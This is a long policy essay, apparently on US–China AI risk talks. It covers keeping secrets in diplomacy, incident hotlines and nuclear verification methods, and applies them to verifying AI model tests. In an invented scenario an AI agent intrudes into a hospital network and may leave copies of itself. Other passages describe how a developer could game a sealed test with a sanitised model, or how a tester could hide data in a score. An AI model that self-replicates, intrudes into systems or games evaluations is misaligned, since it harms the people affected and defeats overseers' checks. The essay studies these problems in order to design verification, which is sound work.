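Ryan Hass, a former White House official who directs the China centre at Brookings, thinks the 2024 Geneva meeting failed partly because the two sides arrived with different ideas of what it was for. He called it "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) and wants the governments to align their agendas before the next talks.

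An agreed agenda also protects secrets, because a subject that every delegation must discuss reveals nothing by coming up, as the biological weapons example showed. Proposing a subject for the agenda can still reveal something, and one remedy is to keep the same headings at every session. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue with four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting procedures for reporting incidents, and reviewing incidents afterwards. If these became permanent headings, their presence on the agenda would reveal nothing, though each side could still notice how long the other spent on each. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask for public comments on what the talks should cover, as it did for the planned US–China Board of Trade. He wants the outside expertise, but Beijing would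 also learn less when Washington raised a topic that a university had already proposed in public.

Delegates can brief from published documents. When Semenov discussed launch on warning in 1970, he cited the American defence secretary's Senate testimony, so he did not have to draw on Soviet intelligence. An American could likewise present a company's system card. If the card covered 12 dangers and she discussed only one, her choice would reveal a priority, so it would be safer to go through the whole card. The other side could already have read it, however, and will probably have questions that the card does not answer. Delegates can take those questions away and reply later, as Ogarkov advised Semenov to do.

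Invented scenarios let people discuss an emergency without describing a real one. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* describes a United Nations plan for an exercise in early 2025 for national officials to practise using a global directory of contacts for cyber incidents. In 2024, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published scenarios for an AI hotline, including one in which an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Outsiders are better authors, because a scenario written by an official with access to secret tests can reveal as much as a question. Delegates can still give something away by objecting that a detail is unrealistic.

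Before a meeting, reviewers can check what a delegation plans to say, as Washington did with Smith's SALT statements. Singer wants the American government to work with the leading AI developers so that its delegates do not accidentally reveal company secrets or national security information. He would let the two sides compare how they organise red teams, but not how they try to extract sensitive data from models or what specialist knowledge, such as biology, they feed into models. Developers are well placed to spot dangerous details, but they also have commercial reasons to object to harmless ones, so officials need their own technical staff to judge the objections.

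### In the room and afterwards

A delegation can authorise one person to speak on each subject. On 24 September 2026 a New York Times reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether Beijing had agreed to an emergency hotline for AI, as Bessent had said. Guo neither confirmed nor denied it. According to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026), he pointed to statements China had already published and told the reporter to ask the responsible department. The State Council announced the channel two days later.

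Governments can also divide subjects between diplomats and engineers. PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* describes a December 2022 Russian proposal for the UN directory, under which each country would name a diplomatic contact for political issues and a technical contact to share data on threats and incidents. Like the Soviet diplomats in SALT, the diplomatic contact would have little to leak but might misunderstand a warning.

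Debriefing helps a government notice what its delegates could not see individually. Suppose a Chinese visitor asks one American how long her company took to train a model, and asks another how many chips it used. If the answers are 90 days and 20,000 chips, he can work out that training took about 1.8 million chip-days, a figure the company may never have published. Neither question would have seemed strange to the person asked. An official who debriefed both Americans could spot the pattern and warn the next delegation, although the visitor would still have the figure. Debriefing depends on honest and complete answers, as the Peter Lee case showed.

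Governments can limit what they give away for nothing by exchanging information in small steps. If each side divides what it is willing to share into ten equal parts and stops when the other fails to respond, each risks giving away only one part without getting anything back. This does not work for a secret that is a single fact, such as the existence of an unreleased model. Kimmel wants a working group on one or two subjects to begin with information that does little harm to share and move on to closer cooperation.

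Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also makes reciprocity a condition of cooperation. According to AI Safety in China, she says the two countries could exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and red teaming, but that China would not join a compliance system defined by the United States alone. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" discussions and actions, in which neither side makes its safety measures depend on the other's. Parallel action avoids bargaining, which can reveal how much a government values a particular limit, but reciprocity protects better against a partner who takes information and offers none.

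### Official disclosure rules

Under the National Disclosure Policy, American officials may give classified military information to a foreign government only if doing so serves American foreign policy and military objectives and brings the United States a benefit at least equal to the information's value. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and officials must disclose no more than the purpose requires. An interagency committee can approve exceptions. The United States could hardly expect China to keep American secrets from its own intelligence services, so an American delegation would ordinarily be limited to unclassified material. Officials must also avoid creating a false impression that the United States is ready to share classified information, which discourages them from hinting at what they might disclose in a later meeting.

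Intelligence agencies have separate rules for releasing what they collect. Many AI secrets belong to companies and are not classified. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. A company engineer may also need an export licence before explaining controlled technology to a Chinese delegate. Published information is generally exempt, which gives delegates a legal reason to use it in their briefings.

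After the Cox report, Congress passed a defence budget law in 1999 that prohibits the Pentagon from holding exchanges with the Chinese military if they would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to 12 subjects, including nuclear operations and surveillance. The rule does not bind the Treasury, but it could limit any military part of the AI dialogue.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in diplomacy and in science and technology. Organisations that need to give state secrets to foreigners must get official approval and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The revised law also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if they leaked. Chinese delegates may find it hard to tell what counts as a work secret, which gives them good reason to keep to prepared remarks. Neither the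 law nor official statements show who clears the delegation's remarks on AI, or whether companies take part.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, an American participant from MIT, says it lets people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for such long discussions, but they can read the results and adopt or ignore an idea without having committed to anything.

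The dialogue also helps protect secrets, since Chinese listeners learn less about official thinking from a question asked by Hass than from the same question asked by Bessent. Hass says that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others suddenly moved the discussion forward. Participants in a permanent forum can wait for such progress, while officials who have promised results by the next summit may feel pressure to offer something sensitive.

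But the participants who make the dialogue useful also make it more likely to reveal information. Hass helped to run Xi's previous state visit to the United States, and Edelman spent years in a UN group of government experts on cybersecurity. Chinese listeners have reason to treat their guesses as informed, much as Moscow treated Harriman's. Former officials must still protect the classified information they learned in government, but that duty does not cover their guesses about current policy or what friends at AI companies have told them. A government that wants deniability also cannot easily review their remarks beforehand or correct them later.

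Information from unofficial meetings can also reach the public. Edelman said in the podcast that Chinese counterparts were among those worried about non-state groups combining AI with biology, and that people in Beijing admit the technology is moving faster than their government can manage. Both remarks are very general, and his counterparts may not have minded him sharing them. There is no public evidence that a serious secret has leaked from the dialogue, but the participants might not know if one had.

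Other unofficial visitors have made it harder to tell private views from official ones. Before the Beijing summit, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that they had gone to China "not as government representatives" but had made "the American case" on loss of control over AI. Their hosts could reasonably have wondered how much of that case came from Washington.

### Narrow talks and mixed delegations

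MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practices. They would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source developers off the agenda, and would postpone discussion of red lines until the two sides have built some trust. McGuire wants the talks to lead to constraints on AI development, mostly China's, and Paul Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines.

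Limiting the talks to technical practices would avoid revealing disputes over thresholds, but it would also have people who know secrets discuss their own work. MacCarthy and Schonander want frequent contact between specialists in key government agencies, and senior officials to attend with technical experts. They mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top committee. Triolo thinks such a senior figure would help only if both sides also sent people with "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise".

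According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution clearly controls model testing, release decisions or risk talks with China. The analysis lists nine American bodies that have a role in governing advanced AI and describes a similar problem in Beijing. Godek and Elmgren suggest a coordinating group with specialised subgroups that would include technical officials and industry representatives.

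A delegation could pair an official who speaks with an expert who listens and advises. The official would know which subjects were politically sensitive, and the expert could recognise technical details that should stay private. But if the expert never spoke, the other side could not question someone who had run the tests, which was the reason for inviting her. One compromise is to let her answer questions about published work and take any others away for review.

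Nine bodies could review a briefing over several weeks, but they could not all review a warning that must be sent within an hour. Officials can shorten that review by agreeing on the message format and clearing each field before an incident.

### Warnings between Washington and Moscow

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement did not require them to explain how the incident had happened or how the weapon worked. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if the objects could create such a risk. That duty was more revealing, because a report would show what the sender's radars could detect.

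The United States and the Soviet Union were to use their hotline, a text link opened in 1963, for urgent messages. Its operators sent test messages every hour, including passages from literature. The Americans reportedly avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* in case the Russians took the bear as a reference to their country.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres mostly exchanged notices required by treaties, using standard formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gave at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, with the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notice stayed valid for four days, so it did not reveal the exact launch time. The other side could avoid mistaking a test for an attack without learning the test's purpose.

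A fixed message format is easier to translate and gives a frightened official fewer words to choose. The format can also hide a government's reasons for staying silent, because if every notice has the same three fields, the other side learns nothing from the absence of a fourth.

In 2013 the United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents. Technical teams would exchange data about malicious software, the risk-reduction centres would handle formal inquiries about serious incidents, and a secure telephone line would be used in crises. These separate channels let engineers ask about suspicious software without starting a diplomatic dispute. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres' link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

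If a channel carries only emergencies, anyone who learns that it has been used also learns that something serious has happened. Suppose the United States and China sent a routine message every week and had two emergencies a year. A foreign intelligence service that could see the traffic but not read it would see 54 messages, only two of which, or about 4%, concerned an emergency. An emergency message sent at three in the morning would still stand out, unless the two sides exchanged messages every hour, as the hotline operators did.

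If both sides also report minor accidents, sending a message reveals less, because the receiver can no longer assume that the sender is alarmed. The official who reads the message will still learn of any emergency it describes. But people may ignore a channel full of minor reports, and routine notices can fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An urgent AI warning would need a mark that made the receiver act at once, and that mark would reveal that the sender was worried.

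The UN's system for cyber contacts tries to keep communication active even when there has been no attack. Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals* describes simple communication checks, joint exercises, and a rule that neither contact may share information with third parties unless both agree. That rule would matter for AI warnings, since a government will write more frankly if it does not expect its message to appear in the press.

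### American calls to Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House's Asia coordinator, said that the couple of times Washington had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach China's defence minister over the Defense Telephone Link. Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

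The balloon case suggests that silence can be a political choice that better equipment would not change. Silence may also protect information. An officer who answers before leaders have decided what to say might reveal that the leaders do not yet know what has happened, and a quick answer shows how fast officers and leaders can reach each other. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* identifies weaknesses in the existing lines' speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A written message would help with some of these, because the receiver could send it to specialists and would not have to respond on the spot.

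The evidence for regular, narrow contact is better. Godek and Elmgren base their proposal partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, but they resumed in 2024. In September 2024 China also gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, although no treaty between them required it. The notice disclosed little, and American sensors would have seen the launch anyway.

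### A warning about a hospital

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory enters a Chinese hospital's network at 02:10. The laboratory notices and cuts off the agent at 05:12, and Washington sends a warning at 09:40. The warning might contain the five fields below. All the details are invented.

| Field | Draft entry | What Beijing could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Entry at 02:10, last activity at 05:12 | The Americans needed about three hours to notice and stop the agent |
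| Affected addresses | Three network addresses at the hospital | How much of the intrusion the Americans could see |
| Effects | Files copied on one machine; no known changes to patient records | The Americans have some record of what the agent did |
| Steps taken | Developer ended the agent's access at 05:12 | The developer can stop the agent from a distance |
| Contact | Duty desk, open day and night, with a reference number | Which office handles AI incidents |

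The message leaves out the name of the model, the method of entry and how the Americans found the intrusion. The standard form should have no fields for these, because a blank in a field that Washington normally fills in would attract attention. A warning based on the laboratory's own records would then look much like one based on American spying inside the hospital's network, provided the other fields did not reveal the difference. The contact should be an office, because a named engineer might become a target.

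Even the short version reveals that an American agent can get into at least one hospital network. If the hospital later finds five affected machines, Beijing will also know that the Americans missed two. Washington could hide this by listing all 256 addresses in the hospital's block, but the staff would then have to check 256 machines while treating patients. It could also hide how quickly the laboratory reacted by giving a window from midnight to 06:00, but this would double the period of records the hospital had to search.

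The hospital could use these five fields to disconnect the listed machines, look for damage around the stated times and call the duty desk. But without knowing how the agent got in, it could not close the gap, and other hospitals with the same software would remain exposed. Washington could advise it to disconnect everything from the internet, which would reveal nothing about the method but might stop the hospital from receiving test results from outside laboratories. Advising it to shut down only its remote-access service would be much less disruptive, but would show Chinese engineers where to look for the weakness.

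Another option is to tell the software's maker, which can send a fix to all its customers without mentioning the agent, though this might take days. If the maker is Chinese, rules in force since 2021 require it to report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. Beijing would then learn the method anyway and might use it before other countries had installed the fix.

Without the model's name, the hospital's engineers could not look up how it behaves or judge whether it was likely to have left copies of itself behind. The Americans could advise them to rebuild the affected machines from clean backups, which would protect patients without identifying the model but would suggest that the agent can survive an ordinary clean-up. If the engineers did not know how the Americans had found the intrusion, they also could not tell how complete the list of machines was. Washington could tell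 them that the list might be incomplete, which would reveal little.

Beijing would also want to know whether the intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, has said it is unclear how either government could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. The short message helps a little, because the hospital can check its own records to see whether the agent stopped at 05:12. If it did, the sender knew about the agent and probably controlled it. That would not prove the intrusion was an accident, since a government that had attacked on purpose could also stop at 05:12 and apologise.

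Beijing might be able to say even less if a Chinese AI agent entered an American hospital's computer systems. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, Chinese officials might not know who had started it or how to stop it. Their message might contain only a time, an address and a contact, and Washington might think they were hiding something. To show that the intrusion was an accident, either government would need evidence of who had started the agent and what instructions they had given it. The developer's records of this could also expose the model and the test.

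## Measurements that confirm a fact without showing the design

When a treaty required nuclear weapons scientists to prove something about a bomb, the evidence could expose the bomb's design, much as a developer's records could expose an AI model. The scientists eased this trade-off between transparency and security by building instruments that don't record sensitive signals, or that measure something secret but display only an agreed result.

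### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. For years they disagreed about how to check the limit, and neither ratified the treaty. American seismologists estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union, without good data on the rock at the test sites. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb 1988) reports that the US State Department thought these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

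The Reagan administration wanted to measure the size of nuclear explosions with a method called CORRTEX. A nuclear explosion drives a shock wave through the surrounding rock, and a larger explosion drives it faster. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it advances, and a recorder on the surface measures the remaining length by timing electrical pulses sent down the cable and back.

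Los Alamos scientists used an approximate formula for the shock wave's distance from the bomb, *R* = 6.29 × *W*^(1/3) × (*t* / *W*^(1/3))^0.475, where *R* is in metres, *W* is the yield in kilotons and *t* is the time in thousandths of a second. After one thousandth of a second, the shock wave has travelled about 15.1 metres from a 150-kiloton explosion and about 17.1 metres from a 300-kiloton one. Doubling the yield moves the wave only two metres further, so the cable has to be very close. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Americans needed a cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast, while the Soviets preferred to record earth tremors from many miles away.

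Placing instruments and people that close to a bomb could reveal more than its yield. Foreign monitors would be present during the eight to ten weeks that crews needed to drill the holes and install the equipment. The monitors also had to examine the outside of the bomb's canister, because a long canister could distort the shock wave. Lamb wrote that for some experimental weapons, even the canister could reveal design information. The cable would also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which an expert could analyse to learn about the bomb's design and performance.

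American engineers therefore designed the CORRTEX recorder not to measure the sensitive signals. Lamb noted that the United States could insist that the Soviets use similar equipment in Nevada, and that both sides could put their recorders in Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block electrical signals. A National Archives list of documents given to the Soviets includes a preliminary evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device". Scientists could also have estimated the yield by analysing radioactive debris, but governments seldom considered this for treaties because the debris can reveal how a bomb works.

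The two governments agreed to try out their methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Twenty experts from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988, and in May the governments signed an agreement that ran to 105 pages with its annex. The Americans exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviets exploded one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side could place cables in the hole that held the other's bomb and in a second hole nearby.

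The Soviet Union originally suggested that each country supply the bomb for the other's test site. The monitoring side would then have known the bomb's design and could have checked the instruments against the yield it expected. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb, so the monitors had no independent figure for the yield. The two sides agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield.

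According to press reports that Lamb cites, the Americans expected the Nevada test to yield about 140 kilotons, and their seismic data agreed. But one of their CORRTEX cables gave slightly more than 150 kilotons and the other slightly more than 160. If the true yield was 140 and CORRTEX was as accurate as the State Department claimed, both readings would be that high only about once in 300 experiments. The Energy Department reportedly decided to analyse the debris as well. After the Semipalatinsk test, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). The administration had been promoting the method since 1983, so its statement is weak evidence that the method was accurate.

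The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making possible the treaty's ratification in 1990. The new protocol, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), let each side use the cable method on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and inspect the site of any test above 35. These rights began 200 days after the treaty took effect in December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so the method had little chance to become routine.

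Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, later said that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Engineers could limit what a recorder captured, but not what experienced weapons scientists worked out from months of conversation. There is no public evidence that either side lost a design secret this way.

Governments have also limited what cameras can record. Under the Open Skies Treaty, member countries fly unarmed aircraft with standard sensors over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues note that the parties fix the resolution of the sensors in advance. A camera can therefore be sharp enough to count tanks without showing the details of their equipment. The country being observed may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own.

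### Plutonium behind an information barrier

In 1996 Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started looking for a way to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent international monitoring. The shape and composition of the plutonium were still secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not let international inspectors learn a design. *The Trilateral Initiative* is an account of the project by Shea, the IAEA official who ran its office until it ended in 2002.

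The working group first looked for an instrument that could make any measurement without being able to pick up secret information. It found none, so it chose information barriers, which would let the instrument measure the plutonium in full but show the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

The inspector needed to confirm that each container held plutonium, that the plutonium was weapons-grade, and that there was at least an agreed amount. The scientists used gamma rays to identify the type of plutonium and combined them with neutron counts to estimate its mass. Plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The inspector would see the same "pass" for an object with a ratio of 12 as for one with a ratio of 15, and would not learn either ratio.

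These checks could not show that the object had ever been part of a weapon. The group had considered confirming that each item was a particular model of warhead, but decided that this raised far greater security problems. Published thresholds also help an owner who wants to cheat. If the minimum were 2 kilograms and an object contained 4, its owner could secretly remove 1.9 kilograms and still pass. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that once the two sides agree on the thresholds, the owner knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed.

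Both sides also have to trust the same box. The owner of the plutonium worries that hidden electronics might store the secret measurements for the inspector to collect. The inspector worries that the owner has altered the box to show a green light for anything. The box usually stays with the owner between inspections, giving the owner time to tamper with it. Glaser and colleagues argue that information barriers make the equipment more complicated, and so harder for either side to check.

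The project still got close to practical use. In 2002 its working group reported no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. The parties had essentially agreed on arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. But the new Bush administration had rejected the broader disarmament agenda that included the project, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate Russian–American agreement on plutonium had also drawn attention away from it. The governments declared the project a success, ended it and left each state to sign its own agreement with the IAEA, which neither did. Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

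Shea blames politics more than technology, and he may be right, though he had spent six years on the project. Technical disagreements between the Russians and Americans also slowed it down. In any case, the inspectors never had to use the equipment year after year against an owner with a strong reason to cheat.

Britain and Norway tested similar ideas from 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners needed a way for Norwegians to help check a warhead's dismantling without learning how to make one. The UK government's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012) lists two areas of work, an information barrier and *managed access*, which means letting inspectors into a site under restrictions that protect its secrets. In December 2008 the teams playing host and inspector negotiated the inspectors' access and toured the buildings.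 In June 2009 the inspectors followed the dismantling of one notional warhead.

The two countries practised the procedures, but no agreement required them. The British government described the aim as developing tools for "possible future use". Earlier arms treaties limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count without examining a warhead, so governments could carry out the treaties they had signed without accepting a device for checking warheads.

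### Checks that never record the secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If both buckets now contain 5,249 marbles, the bags were equal, but Bob can't tell whether they held 37 marbles each or 370.

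If Alice had made one pair unequal to hide a difference between the bags, Bob would leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten. They can repeat the procedure until he is satisfied.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies this to warheads. The owner fires neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors. Denser parts block more neutrons, so the detectors would normally record a kind of X-ray picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly exposes each detector beforehand to exactly as many neutrons as the warhead will block at that point.

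Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and a genuine warhead lets 300 through at that spot. The owner preloads the detector with 700. After the test it shows about 1,000. Another detector, behind a thinner part of the warhead that lets 600 through, gets a preload of 400 and also shows about 1,000. The inspector sees the same number everywhere, which she could have predicted without the test.

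The random variation in the counts also has to look the same in every detector. Neutron counts vary by about the square root of their average, so a count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32. If the owner could preload exactly 700, only the 300 neutrons from the test would vary, by about 17. After enough repeated tests, an inspector could square 17 and learn that the warhead let about 300 neutrons through. Preloading the detector with real neutrons prevents this because the preload varies too, so the combined variation is about 32 however the 1,000 is split.

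A fake warhead that lets through 350 neutrons would bring the total to 1,050, which exceeds the expected 1,000 by about 1.6 times the usual variation. A genuine warhead would give a reading that high about 6% of the time, so one detector's reading is weak evidence of a fake. If nine detectors each showed the same excess, their combined total would be 9,450 instead of 9,000. That excess is about 4.7 times the usual variation for the total, and a genuine warhead would produce it about once in a million tests. In practice, a fake might differ from a genuine warhead in only a few places, so inspectors would need many detectors and repeated tests from different angles.

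The owner could also cheat by preparing preloads of 650 to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector needs one warhead that she already believes is genuine, such as one she picked from a deployed missile. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead. If she puts the false set behind the genuine warhead, the totals are 950 there and 1,050 behind the fake. The owner therefore escapes detection only half the time in one round, and only about once in 32 attempts over five rounds.

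Cheating also gives away some of the owner's secrets, because the two wrong totals show how much the fake differs from the real warhead at that point. An honest owner who places the warhead slightly out of line could give away secrets in the same way. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests that the parties photograph the detectors after the test without developing the film. The owner could then check the detectors privately for accidental leaks before releasing them, and the inspector could develop the film later to confirm that the owner had not changed anything.

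The 2014 work relied on computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). In place of a warhead, they used five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium, arranged in a pattern under an aluminium cover. Their seven detectors had no electronics to tamper with. Each contained tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the researchers counted the bubbles.

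When the researchers tested an identical arrangement, the seven counts scattered randomly around the expected total of 1,191. They then tried four fakes. Three showed up clearly, one with the pattern swapped from left to right, one with a steel cube added and one with a steel cube removed. The fourth replaced one steel cube with aluminium. Chance alone would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so they recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for changes that small.

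The experiment showed that the basic method works, but only tested it on simple objects viewed from one angle, with neutrons of one energy and no nuclear material. The researchers also acted as both owner and inspector, so nobody tried to cheat. They calculated that if nine of ten warheads presented were fakes, and the detectors missed a mismatch 10% of the time, the owner would escape detection in one round 19% of the time. In one case out of ten, the owner would escape because the only genuine preload happened to go to the only genuine warhead. In the other nine, the owner would escape a tenth of the time because the detectors missed a mismatch.

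A later experiment in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* hid the object's design in a different way. The owner places a plutonium filter in the beam without telling the inspector its thickness, so she sees only the combined effect of the filter and the object. She still learns an upper limit on the object's plutonium, because if the two together contain 6 kilograms, the object cannot contain more than 6. The researchers calculated that a filter of one or two kilograms would make that limit too high to be useful.

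Researchers have kept proposing alternatives. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* suggests using a neural network to judge encrypted measurements, but also says that nobody has fully worked out an optimal procedure after decades of research. None of these methods can find an undeclared warhead.

### Testing an AI model that the other side cannot see

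The United States and China have not publicly run an AI equivalent of the 1988 experiment. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour joint research on verification, cite that experiment as a precedent. Much of the technology for checking AI claims already exists, though engineers developed it for other purposes.

In the simplest arrangement, each country would test its own models against an agreed standard and announce whether they passed. Neither side would see the other's models, questions or elicitation methods. But either government could lie, or could mistakenly announce that a dangerous model was harmless because its testers had given up too early.

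A *cryptographic hash* would make it harder to change records later without detection. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. An American laboratory could send Beijing only the hash of its test records. If a dispute arose a year later, the laboratory could show the records to a reviewer both sides accepted, who would recalculate the hash to check that nobody had edited them since the hash was sent.

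The laboratory has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. If the file contained only a danger level from 1 to 20, a Chinese analyst could instantly hash all 20 possible files and see which one matched. If it also contained a random number she did not know, she could not reproduce the hash.

Hashing is routine in computer security, but it only proves that a file has not changed, not that its contents were true to begin with. An AI company could reduce this problem by automatically committing to a hash of its agents' activity logs every hour, before anyone knew there would be an incident. If one of its agents later entered a Chinese hospital's network, the company would have had very little time to invent a harmless version of events.

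A reviewer could also use the logs to check whether anyone had instructed the agent to attack the hospital, and report only the answer, without making the logs public. The company could divide its records into 10,000 entries, commit to each one separately, and later open a sample chosen by the other side. If 1% of the entries were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the reviewer would also see about 297 genuine entries, which might show how the agent worked. Beijing would also have to believe that the reviewer could recognise a false entry.

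*Sealed hardware* would go further by keeping the records inside a machine. Chip makers already sell processors that encrypt a program's data while the program is running, so that the owner of the computer cannot read it. The processor can also sign a statement that identifies the program it is running. An AI test might proceed as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the test program and agree that it will output only "pass" or "fail".
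2. The developer encrypts the model, and the tester encrypts the questions, so that only the approved program on that processor can read them.
3. The program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
4. The processor signs the result and erases everything else.

This kind of hardware keeps the model hidden from the tester and the questions hidden from the developer. Companies already use it to protect commercial data, but using it to test a rival's secret model is still a proposal, and the difficulties are similar to those of the information barrier. Someone has to build the machine, and American firms design many of the most advanced AI chips, so Chinese officials would reasonably fear a backdoor. Americans would fear that Chinese engineers with physical access to the machine could defeat its protection, as security researchers have done with several versions.

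If the machine is in China, an American company would be sending its most valuable file there in encrypted form. If it is in the United States, Chinese testers would be sending their questions there, and an American engineer might extract them and learn what worries Beijing. Questions are much easier to replace than a frontier model, so the machine would probably have to stay with the developer, and the testers could write new questions for each test.

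Both sides also have to check the test's output. A score with four decimal places has 10,000 possible values, and a dishonest tester could hide a fact about the model in the last few digits. A pass-or-fail result leaves much less room for this.

A harder problem is that sealed tests make it difficult to draw out everything a model can do. Suppose a model fails 100 hacking tasks because it keeps typing one command in the wrong format. A tester who could read its attempts would notice and correct the instructions within minutes, but a tester outside the sealed machine would see only "fail". If the model succeeds, she knows it has the ability, but if it fails, she may only have tested it badly. An agreement not to build dangerous models would depend mostly on failed tests. The designers could let her program try many sets of instructions automatically, though it would still miss problems that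 nobody had anticipated.

The tester also has to know she has the right model. A company could submit a version trained to refuse all questions about hacking and keep the unrestricted version for itself. If the model has been released, she could compare the sealed model's answers with those customers receive, but she has nothing to compare an unreleased model with. A warhead inspector has the same problem without a warhead she knows to be genuine. The two governments could require data centres to report the hash of every model they run, but that would create a new list of secrets to protect, and a company could still run a copy on undeclared computers.

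Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. A developer would prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular test result, without revealing the model. Such proofs require far more computing than running the model, which makes them impractical for long tests on the largest systems. They also would not fix poor elicitation or detect undeclared copies.

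Joint exercises are easier, and allies have already held them. Bucknall and colleagues mention one by the American and British AI safety institutes. American and Chinese testers could begin with an open-weight model, so neither country would have to expose a secret one. Each team would test the model at home and then compare results with the other.

The comparison would still reveal something about the testers. If the American team got the model to complete 70% of the hacking tasks and the Chinese team got it to complete 40%, both would learn that the Americans were better at elicitation. The Chinese team would also learn that its tests of other models had probably missed a lot, which might make everyone safer. The governments could reveal less by checking only whether both teams reached the same conclusion about an agreed threshold.

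### What a yes or no gives away

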